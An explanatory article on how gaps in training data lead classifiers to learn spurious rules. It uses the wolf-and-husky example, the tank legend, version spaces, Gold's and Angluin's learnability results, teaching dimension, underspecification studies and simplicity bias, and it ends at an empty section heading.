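# How gaps in training data lead classifiers to learn the wrong concept

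## Classifiers, concepts and missing counterexamples

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of several categories. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted mail, and a medical classifier may sort chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. Many classifiers come from supervised learning, in which engineers collect examples, label each with the correct answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. This procedure, rather than the engineers, produces the decision rule, a relation between inputs and outputs that covers new inputs as well as the labelled ones.

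Engineers normally split the labelled examples at random, train on one part and measure the learned rule's accuracy on the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the random split ensures both parts come from the same source. A high score therefore shows that the rule works on more inputs of the same kind, but not which rule it is. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple adjustable units) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned where the objects were, so it did very well on new pictures with this arrangement but fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between object and position.

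Shape was the right answer only because the people who set the task meant shape. Position sorts the training pictures equally well, and so does the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that an image is a positive example only relative to some concept, and that the correct concept depends on what the user wants. The target concept is therefore the distinction that the classifier is meant to learn, as its designers understand it. A classifier has learned the target concept if its outputs match the answers its designers would give across the inputs that can occur in use, including inputs unlike the training examples. This definition covers only the classifier's behaviour, not whether it understands anything.

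### The wolf and husky table

Suppose someone wants a program to tell wolves from huskies and gathers 500 photographs of each. Every label is correct, but all the wolves are standing on snow and all the huskies on grass.

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 500 photographs | 0 photographs |
| Husky | 0 photographs | 500 photographs |

The animal's shape is a core feature, a property of the input that is part of the target concept. Snow is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes an animal a wolf. A classifier that outputs "wolf" whenever it detects snow has learned a spurious rule, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

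The two zeros are the missing counterexamples. A counterexample is a correctly labelled example on which the target concept and a rival rule give different answers. A wolf on snow is not one, because shape and snow both indicate "wolf". A husky on grass is not one either, because both indicate "husky". Only a husky on snow or a wolf on grass would be a counterexample, and the collection has neither. A test set split off at random also has neither, so the snow rule scores 100 per cent on it.

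Each empty cell is a gap, a kind of input that can occur in use but is absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the combinations of properties that can occur in use. Here, the dataset covers two of the four cells. The correlation between animal and background is complete because the dataset contains no counterexample to the snow rule, but adding ten photographs of huskies on snow would make it incomplete.

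Average accuracy can hide the fault even when the test data contain counterexamples. Suppose a test set has 1,000 new photographs, with 950 showing the familiar wolves on snow and huskies on grass, 25 showing huskies on snow and 25 showing wolves on grass. The snow rule gets the first 950 right, or 95 per cent, and the other 50 wrong. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the classifier does worst, and is zero in this case.

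Shape and snow both fit all thousand photographs, so the table does not determine which rule a learner will adopt. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data, and it depends partly on the learner's design. For example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, cannot learn the position rule for stars and moons.

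### Rules that are too broad and rules that are too narrow

If a classifier is meant to recognize wolves, photographs of wolves are positive examples and photographs of huskies are negative ones. Filling the gaps in the training data one at a time shows how each one affects what the classifier learns.

If the collector adds wolves on grass but still no huskies on snow, the plain snow rule fails on the training data, but the rule "wolf-shaped, or on snow" fits every photograph. In use, that rule labels huskies on snow as wolves, because missing negatives make the learned rule too broad. If the collector instead adds huskies on snow but no wolves on grass, the rule "wolf-shaped, and on snow" fits every photograph. It then fails to identify wolves on grass, because missing positives make the learned rule too narrow. When both kinds of photograph are missing, the plain snow rule makes both errors.

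Image classifiers make both kinds of error. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label a green, hilly landscape without animals as a herd of grazing sheep, and networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. An earlier paper, Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), illustrates missing negatives with boats. If every boat in a dataset floats on water, a classifier needs many images of rivers, lakes and seas without boats to learn to attend to the boat. The paper illustrates missing positives with a dataset whose cars are all racing cars seen from behind, from which no reasonable algorithm could infer that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

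Torralba and Efros also measured the effect of narrow negatives. They trained car detectors on six image datasets, each with its own positives and negatives, and tested every detector on its own dataset's cars mixed with negatives from all six. Scores fell by 16 to 20 per cent on three of the datasets, which suggests that the detectors mistook unfamiliar backgrounds and objects for cars. Scores did not fall on ImageNet, a large internet collection with very varied negatives. The detectors were simple by later standards, so the sizes of the falls matter less than the pattern that detectors trained with more varied negatives coped better with new ones.

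### What a gap is not

Three other faults in data produce similar symptoms but need different remedies. One is wrong labels. If somebody labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", correcting the label fixes the error. Every label in the wolf and husky table is already correct, so relabelling would not help.

Another is random error in a small sample. Someone who photographs ten wolves in a region where half of them stand on grass has about a one in a thousand chance of finding all ten on snow. More photographs from the same region soon correct this error, but a gap lies in the source itself. If the source never yields a wolf on grass, a million photographs will contain none, and if one in a thousand of its wolf photographs shows grass, ten thousand will contain about ten. Geirhos and colleagues found it increasingly evident that larger datasets do not remove opportunities for spurious rules.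 Small samples can also lead to overfitting, where a classifier fits accidents of its training examples and then fails on new examples from the same source, whereas a spurious rule still works on those examples.

The concept itself can also change. If zoologists decided to count wolf-dog hybrids as wolves, some old labels would become wrong even though nothing was missing from the collection. Yudkowsky gives a harder case, in which pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a classifier whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody then had to decide the question. The example is missing, and it has no label until people settle the question. In an ordinary gap, the designers could label the missing example as soon as they saw it.

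### How gaps arise

Many gaps in training data reflect which things usually appear together in the world. Cows graze on grass, and *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* observes that most pictures of microwaves are likely to come from kitchens, with a refrigerator or an oven in view. A representative sample of such scenes will therefore contain few counterexamples.

The way data is collected can create gaps that don't exist in the world. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, an image that shows which pixels influence the output, revealed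 that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Collecting scans from different hospitals can cause the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues report on a pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

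Earlier human decisions also affect what the data contain. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a skin lesion only if it worries them, and according to press reports, one skin-cancer classifier was more likely to output "malignant" when a ruler was in the picture. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* doubts that this would cause harm in practice, since dermatologists will presumably keep measuring the lesions that worry them. That is reasonable where the habit holds, and the ruler misleads the classifier only where it does not, for instance if patients photograph their own skin with a ruler for scale. Earlier treatment decisions distorted hospital data on pneumonia patients with asthma in a related way.

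Annotators, the people who attach the labels, can remove counterexamples even when every label they attach is correct. An annotator who skips doubtful photographs will skip more wolf-like dogs on snow than huskies on lawns. An automatic filter that keeps only images an existing classifier is confident about would tend to have the same effect. Keyword search also filters images. Torralba and Efros found that an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right.

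Researchers disagree about how much these problems distort real collections. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, and it was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reported that modern networks did far better at the same task, even on large and deliberately varied datasets, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) still lists dataset bias as a significant challenge. These results prove that datasets differ, but not that a classifier trained on one of them has learned a spurious rule.

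Tests across datasets come closer to answering that question. When Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others, the average score fell from 53.4 to 27.5. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the classifiers had learned something transferable, because no pairing's score fell to near zero. This seems right for most pairings. But the classifier trained on Caltech-101, a collection of web images cleaned by hand, scored 7.5 on one of the other datasets, where a random ordering of the images would score about 5.

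### The tank story

The best-known illustration of a gap in training data is a story about tanks. In Yudkowsky's telling, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of forest without tanks. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half without error. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and got results no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the empty forest photographs on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The missing combinations, tanks on sunny days and empty forest on cloudy days, correspond to the zeros in the wolf and husky table for wolves without snow and huskies with snow.

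The tank story is probably a legend. Yudkowsky never found an original source, and the versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* differ in the decade, the country, the number of photographs and the clue, which may be the sky, the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. They also differ in the fault. In some, the network fails on more photographs from the same source, which would be overfitting. In the earliest printed version in the collection, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus put the tanks in sunshine and already use the word "legend". *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that Hubert Dreyfus also printed nearly the same passage in a 1992 book without that word.

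The tank story may have an older source. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, reproduced in a comment under *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had checked. The work may have been that of Kanal and Randall (1964), who applied a two-level statistical classifier to complex targets in aerial photographs in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. Earlier reports from the same project describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which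 would have prevented the error in the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that Fredkin's question came to be retold as fact, while secrecy kept any rebuttal out of print. The dates fit, but no document places Fredkin at a talk by Kanal or Randall, so the connection remains a conjecture.

The story of a wolf and husky classifier changed in a similar way as it was retold. Researchers had deliberately trained the classifier badly, so that it relied on snow, but within a year or so an article presented that reliance as an accident.

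*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network is highly unlikely to make the tank error in normal practice, partly because engineers usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a large collection of images, and partly because they deliberately vary the brightness of training images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the error with such a pretrained network, which they trained further on bright photographs of tanks and dark photographs of forest. It separated the training images perfectly but failed to do so on images where brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Prior training on other images was evidently not enough to prevent the error. Their post, written for the company Aligned AI, gives no accuracy figures and does not state whether they varied the brightness during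 training, so the argument that varying brightness makes the error unlikely still stands.

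## Why a gap leaves several rules equally correct

The photographs in the wolf and husky table fit at least two rules, one about shape and one about snow. In a small enough problem, we can count every rule that fits. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" for the set of all rules, within a class fixed in advance, that label every training example correctly. Each new example removes the rules that mislabel it.

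### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose three yes-or-no features describe an animal: a long muzzle, snow underfoot and no collar. Only the muzzle belongs to the target concept. The training data contain animals with all three features, labelled "wolf", and animals with none of them, labelled "husky". The learner considers only rules of the form "an animal is a wolf if it has all of these features", with one, two or three features listed. All seven such rules fit the data, and adding more examples of the same two kinds would leave all seven in the version space.

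The rules give different labels only to animals missing from the data, such as a short-muzzled husky on snow with no collar, or a long-muzzled wolf on grass wearing a radio collar.

| Features the rule requires | Output for the husky | Output for the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Long muzzle | Husky | Wolf |
| Snow | Wolf | Husky |
| No collar | Wolf | Husky |
| Long muzzle, snow | Husky | Husky |
| Long muzzle, no collar | Husky | Husky |
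| Snow, no collar | Wolf | Husky |
| Long muzzle, snow, no collar | Husky | Husky |

Adding the husky to the training data removes the three rules that ignore the muzzle and leaves four. Adding the wolf as well leaves only the muzzle rule.

Within this class, the wolf alone would have been enough, since the muzzle rule is the only one of the seven that labels it correctly. Adding rules of the form "any of these features" brings the total to eleven. Four of these label the wolf correctly, but three of the four are too broad, such as "long muzzle or snow". Four also label the husky correctly, but three of those are too narrow. Both animals are now needed to single out the muzzle rule, so the number of counterexamples a dataset needs depends on what other rules the learner could have adopted.

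In the extreme case, the learner can adopt any rule. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of animal, and so 2^8 = 256 ways of labelling them. The original data fix two of the eight labels, which leaves 2^6 = 64 rules. For any kind of animal not in the data, 32 of these rules give "wolf" and 32 give "husky", so the data provide no guidance on how to label it. Adding both counterexamples still leaves 16 rules, and narrowing them to one requires a labelled example of every kind of animal. To generalise, a learner therefore needs an inductive bias, either a restriction on the rules it can adopt or a preference among those that fit the data.

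A single pair of conflicting labels is also enough to empty a version space. If two animals have identical features but one is labeled "wolf" and the other "husky", no rule fits both. Practical learners tolerate some errors, so for them the relevant set is the rules that fit about equally well.

### Near misses

A collarless husky on snow has every feature of the training wolves except the long muzzle. Patrick Winston, in his doctoral work at MIT around 1970, called such an example a near miss. His program learned descriptions of block structures, such as an arch made of two upright blocks supporting a third. A teacher would present an arch and then a near miss, such as the same blocks with the two uprights touching. The touching was the only relevant difference, so the program added a requirement that the uprights not touch.

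In the three-feature example, huskies that more closely resemble the training wolves remove more rules. The huskies in the original data lack all three features and remove none of the seven rules. A husky that stands on snow but has a collar and a short muzzle differs from the training wolves in two respects. It removes only the snow rule, because either the collar or the muzzle could explain its label. The near miss, which differs in only one respect, removes three rules.

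This reasoning depends on a correct label, a teacher who already knows which differences could matter, and a learner whose description includes all of those differences. Winston's program worked with descriptions of blocks, which could easily be made to differ in only one way. Two photographs that seem to differ only in the animal may also differ in lighting, camera or season.

### Learning from positive examples alone

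Many datasets contain plenty of positive examples but few useful negative ones. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can achieve with no negative examples. He studied languages as sets of sentences, but his argument applies to any concept with members. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the assumptions. The learner receives an endless sequence of members of the target concept, in any order and with repeats allowed, and every member appears at least once. The learner guesses the concept after each example, and it succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. A class of concepts is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every concept in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

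Gold proved that some simple classes are not learnable in this sense. One such class contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers. Suppose we show a learner the number 1 until it guesses {1}, then 1s and 2s until it guesses {1, 2}, and continue in the same way. If the guesses keep growing forever, the sequence contains every whole number, but the learner never settles on the set of all of them. If the learner never guesses one of the finite sets, it sees that set's numbers forever and fails to learn it.

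Positive examples never contradict a guess that is too broad. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how negative examples solve this problem. The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until a negative example shows that some number, say 7, is not in the set. Only six candidates then remain, and positive examples can determine which is right.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive examples suffice for learning a class of concepts. Each concept in the class must have a finite set of members, called a tell-tale, that no narrower concept in the class fully contains. Once every member of the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess that concept without risking a guess that is too broad. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in Gold's class, because any finite collection of numbers also fits inside one of the finite sets. *(Im)possibility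 of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) restates Angluin's result that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for learning a class from positive examples.

*Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) recounts that Gold also showed every finite class is learnable. The seven rules about wolves form such a class. A learner that always guesses the narrowest rule that fits the wolves it has seen will end on the right one, provided every kind of wolf eventually appears. If the source never yields a wolf off the snow, the same learner settles on a rule that requires snow and stays there. Gold's impossibility result shows that missing negatives can prevent learning even when no positives are missing. A gap in the positives also defeats learners that would succeed under his assumptions.

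Johnson corrects several misreadings of the theorem. It covers every possible learner, including one that prefers simple rules or treats the absence of an example as evidence. It does not depend on how complicated each concept is. An infinite class in which no two concepts share a member is easy to learn, because one example identifies the concept. Johnson doubts that the theorem reveals much about how children learn language, since it allows unlimited time and perversely chosen sequences of examples.

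Gold's impossibility result does not strictly apply to image classifiers, because images of a fixed size and colour depth are finite in number, and so are the possible rules for classifying them. Johnson makes a simpler point that is more relevant here. If two concepts share some members, a learner that must decide after a fixed number of examples may see only examples that fit both. The same examples could then come from either concept, so no learner can get both right. For example, images of wolves on snow fit both "wolf" and "wolf on snow".

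Recent work uses weaker definitions of success. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a result by Charikar and colleagues on learners that output a short list of candidates and succeed if the target concept is on it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can succeed on every countable class if it only has to produce new members of the target concept. Such a learner can avoid the uncertain parts of the concept, but a classifier has to label every input it receives.

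### The fewest examples that identify a concept

Gold's sequences may be badly ordered, so they don't show how few examples would be enough if someone chose them well. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns measured this in 1995 with the teaching dimension. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) gives their definition, in which a teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples.

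Among the seven rules, "long muzzle" has a teaching set of one example, the wolf whose only feature is a long muzzle. The rule that requires all three features has a teaching set of three huskies, each lacking a different feature. No rule in the class needs more than three examples, so the class has a teaching dimension of three. With twenty features, the class has 1,048,575 rules, but twenty well-chosen examples are always enough to identify the correct one. If the learner may adopt any rule, the teaching dimension equals the number of possible inputs, which is eight for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty.

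Some concepts are hard to teach even in a class of very simple rules. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) discusses the class in which each concept contains either a single input or nothing. One positive example identifies any of the single-input concepts, but a teacher has to present every input with a negative label to show that the concept is empty. Showing that a rule has no exceptions takes many examples for the same reason, if the learner hasn't ruled out any exception in advance.

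The paper also describes an infinite class in which no concept has a finite teaching set, although the class has a VC dimension of one. The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs to reach a low average error on inputs from the same source. A learner can therefore do well on an ordinary test after relatively few examples, even though no finite dataset identifies any concept in the class exactly.

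*Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) defines a positive teaching set, a variant of the teaching set that allows only positive examples. The rule that requires all three features has no positive teaching set, because every animal that satisfies it also satisfies the other six rules.

The teaching dimension is a poor guide to how many photographs a real project needs. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classic theory assumes a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the data, whereas modern learners select a single rule by weighing fit against some measure of simplicity. A learner that already prefers the target rule may need fewer examples. The teacher must also know the target and the set of possible rivals, and the search for examples can still be slow. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves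 that learning with the minimum number of queries is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Someone who collects photographs at random may wait a very long time for one of the wolf in a radio collar.

### Why a held-out test set misses the error

All seven rules, like the snow rule in the wolf and husky table, score 100 per cent on a test set split off from their own data. Two rules can score differently only if the test set contains inputs on which their outputs differ. If the source yields no such inputs, the rules can't be told apart by using a larger test set or by splitting the data again and averaging the results.

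Counterexamples may be rare rather than absent. If one photograph in a thousand is a counterexample to the snow rule, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a test set of 3,000 about a 5 per cent chance. Counterexamples this rare lower the snow rule's average score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. For a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time, chance alone typically moves the score on 10,000 test images by about twice that much.

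*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews to keep only positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not. A language model trained on 4,038 of these reviews learned to predict a positive rating whenever ambiance came up. The researchers then tested it on 4,279 counterexamples. This test was more informative than a random split of the filtered reviews, which would have contained no counterexamples.

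### The underspecification study

The three-feature example is artificial, and engineers cannot list every rule a neural network might learn. But they can train the same network several times and compare the results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, a large group based mainly at Google, did this for systems close to practical use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers with equally strong held-out scores. This set of classifiers is the practical counterpart of a version space.

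D'Amour and colleagues distinguish data that fail to separate several rules from data in which a spurious feature improves the held-out score. Surgeons' ink marks around a skin lesion, for example, may reflect information that the image lacks, so the best-scoring rule has to use them. Two classifiers trained the same way should then share the same defect. If the data don't separate the rules, arbitrary details of training can determine which one a classifier learns, and classifiers trained the same way may behave differently.

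To test for this, the researchers retrained each system many times, usually changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. They checked that scores on held-out data stayed nearly equal, then compared the copies on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 51 per cent of images, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary images of the same classes. Thirty copies of a network with much more prior training disagreed less, but their disagreement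 still rose from 9 per cent on the ordinary images to 25 per cent on ObjectNet.

Other parts of the study involve recognisable gaps or spurious features. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure by choosing different representatives from groups of closely correlated gene variants. All did about equally well on British participants, but those scores were barely related to performance on non-British participants (a rank correlation of 0.135). They also made 100 classifiers that decide which person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

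The pronoun result is the strongest evidence of spurious rules, because the stress test targets a known spurious feature and the classifiers relied on it to different degrees. The results for pixelated images are harder to interpret, since low accuracy on them does not show which features a network used. Comparing retrained copies of a network also misses any wrong rule that all the copies share, such as relying on snow rather than shape, because the copies will agree. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call retraining a conservative test, which explores only part of the set of possible classifiers.

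Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recogniser six times with different random seeds. The word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. For a model about four times larger, trained with three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical researchers need stronger evidence before claiming that one model beats another, because two runs of the same model can differ significantly.

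An engineer might train many copies of a network and keep the one that does best on a stress test, but the best copy on one test set may not be the best on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this for copies trained from different random seeds, measuring how reliably each kept its output under tiny changes to an image. For handwritten digits, the best seeds on one test set remained the best on another, with correlations of at least 96.6 per cent, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent.

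### The argument from natural concepts

One objection to the counting argument is that classifiers do learn useful concepts from modest datasets. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 2^1,048,576 rules, and no modest dataset could exclude all but one of them, so learners must favour a small set of rules from the start. If those are the natural categories that people also use, a few examples should be enough to pick out the right one, and most of the other rules in the version space would not matter in practice.

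The premise is sound, but gaps can still do harm because a spurious rule can be natural too. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with the tank story. Someone looking at the labelled photographs could see several sensible concepts in them: tanks or no tanks, sunny or cloudy, bright or dim. Brightness is the simplest, and the entry suggests that a learner would probably find it first. More examples may not help. If the system asks its user to label random patterns of medium brightness, the user will answer "no tank" each time, and the system will refine its brightness threshold without learning to detect tanks.

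Human preferences do not always favour the target either. In *CURI*, a set of tests for learning concepts from a few examples, Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2021) describe a scene of two blue spheres that someone calls "daxy". The word might mean "only blue spheres", "only spheres" or "only two objects". Drawing on earlier psychology, they say that people give more weight to the more specific of two concepts that fit. This is sensible when the examples are a fair sample, since a broader concept would normally produce more varied examples. But a person who applied this preference to the three-feature data would choose the narrowest rule, which requires snow and a missing collar as well as a long muzzle.

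Favouring natural concepts also helps less when a concept's exact boundary depends on human purposes. A learner may quickly pick up typical cases of deception and still misjudge a true statement made to mislead. That error may matter a great deal, unlike a disagreement over whether a borderline text is poetry.

The objection therefore holds only when the rule a learner favours agrees with the target concept on inputs missing from the data. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does in the case of shape and snow.

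## Which rule a learner adopts, and how many counterexamples change it

When a rule based on shape and a rule based on snow both classify every training photograph correctly, the details of training determine which one a classifier learns. A classifier with only two weights is small enough to work through by hand.

### The smallest case

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "wolf" and a negative score means "husky". Let shape be +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and let background be +a for snow and −a for grass, where a is the strength of the background signal relative to shape. The training data are those in the wolf and husky table, where every wolf is on snow and every husky is on grass.

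Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Here both weights start at zero. Each photograph contributes an adjustment in the direction of its label (+1 for wolf, −1 for husky) times its feature values, and this adjustment shrinks as the score moves further toward the correct label. A wolf has the features (1, a), so its adjustment is along (1, a). A husky has the features (−1, −a), which multiplied by its label of −1 also give (1, a). Every step therefore adds a positive multiple of (1, a), so the weights become c for shape and ca for background, where c grows as training continues.

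A wolf on grass has the features (1, −a), so its score is c × 1 − ca × a, or c(1 − a²). If a is 1/2, the score is 0.75c and the output is correct. If a is 2, the score is −3c and the output is "husky". The background determines the output whenever a exceeds 1, because a larger feature gets a larger weight, and that weight is then multiplied by a larger value. More training only increases c, so the classifier gives the wrong answer with higher confidence.

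The same calculation applies beyond wolves, and recording the background in different units could reverse the result. Repeating a feature has the same effect as enlarging it. If the background appears as n separate features of size 1, the wolf on grass scores c(1 − n). This matters for photographs because snow may cover most of the pixels.

### Simplicity bias

A neural network has to compute both shape and snow from pixels, and one may be much harder than the other. Standard training tends to produce classifiers that use the simplest features available, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this bias on artificial datasets in which simplicity has an exact meaning. One feature is simpler than another if a decision boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes.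 The simplest feature is linear, with all the negative examples at one end of a line and all the positive ones at the other. In a five-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

One of the datasets had 50 features, one linear and the rest five-slab, and any one of them was enough to predict every label. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's score to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling the other 49 together left the score at 1.0. The researchers also trained networks on 50,000 images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always beside cars and ones always beside trucks. Again, the networks used only one of the two features, the digit.

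The networks relied on the simple, linear feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another version of the data, the linear feature carried almost no information for a tenth of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could be at most 95 per cent accurate, while one using any of the five-slab features could reach 100 per cent. Here simplicity bias lowers accuracy even on data from the same source, so a held-out test could reveal a problem.

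Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to contain a sharp contrast in simplicity, and they only conjecture that the same happens more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), but practical networks have many more.

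### Predictive features and available features

Shape and snow can differ in how reliably they indicate the label and in how easily a network can extract them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They varied the two separately in artificial data, hiding two numbers in each 100-dimensional input. The sign of one number, the core feature, matched the label in 90 per cent of examples. The sign of the other, the spurious feature, matched the label no more often, but the researchers amplified this number to make it more available.

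They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared each network's reliance on the spurious feature with that of the statistically best classifier. The comparison is needed because even the best classifier makes some use of a spurious feature when the core feature is imperfect. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. In one set of tests, where the spurious feature was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and matched the label in 85 per cent of examples, networks with more layers were more biased towards it.

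Linear classifiers showed little of this bias because Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes conflicted, so the training data contained counterexamples and a single set of weights was best. A linear classifier can reach those weights by giving an amplified feature a proportionately smaller weight. The logistic regression result differs because its features were completely correlated. Many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the ratio of 1 to a reflects only the path that training took. More seriously, nonlinear networks stayed biased even with counterexamples in the data.

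Hermann and colleagues also derived this bias mathematically for a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and separation between the classes. If the core feature is right 90 per cent of the time and the spurious feature 85 per cent, the spurious feature dominates when it is amplified only about 1.24 times as much as the core feature. The derivation assumes tightly clustered classes and approximates the network's behaviour, so this figure is rough.

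For images, the researchers drew a coloured circle and a coloured square, each with a colour that predicted the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too heavily on whichever shape was larger, even when it was somewhat less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird always predicted the label correctly in 99 per cent of images, while the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with conflicting backgrounds fell much further than it would for the statistically best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on these images. Backgrounds therefore seem to mislead classifiers partly because they are large and colourful.

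Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of spurious features in trained networks and found that features more correlated with the label were more available. On Waterbirds, the large majority of land birds also acted as a spurious feature, since a classifier can do fairly well by favouring the more common label, whatever the image shows.

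### Filling one empty cell

Suppose a collector fills only one of the two empty cells in the wolf and husky table, adding huskies on snow but no wolves on grass. People would typically notice that huskies appear on both backgrounds, conclude that background is irrelevant, and call a wolf on grass a wolf. The added huskies don't help a learner that compares new animals with stored examples, because a wolf on grass shares neither shape nor background with a husky on snow. It still shares its shape with the wolves and its background with the huskies on grass.

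Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used this difference as a test. They trained classifiers on points in a plane, with 300 points per class, and left one of the four combinations of two features out of training. In one condition, the irrelevant feature varied within one class, as with the added huskies. In the other, it never varied. A linear classifier was equally accurate on the missing combination in both conditions. A Gaussian process, which classifies by similarity to training examples, was much less accurate in the first condition than in the second. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones behaved more like the Gaussian process.

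The same paper shows why the strength of a correlation does not by itself predict what a classifier will do. In the condition that resembles the added huskies, the correlation between the two features was 0.58. Other ways of filling the four cells give the same correlation but lead to different behaviour on the missing combination. Anyone collecting training data therefore needs to know which cells are empty as well as how strongly the features correlate.

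### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

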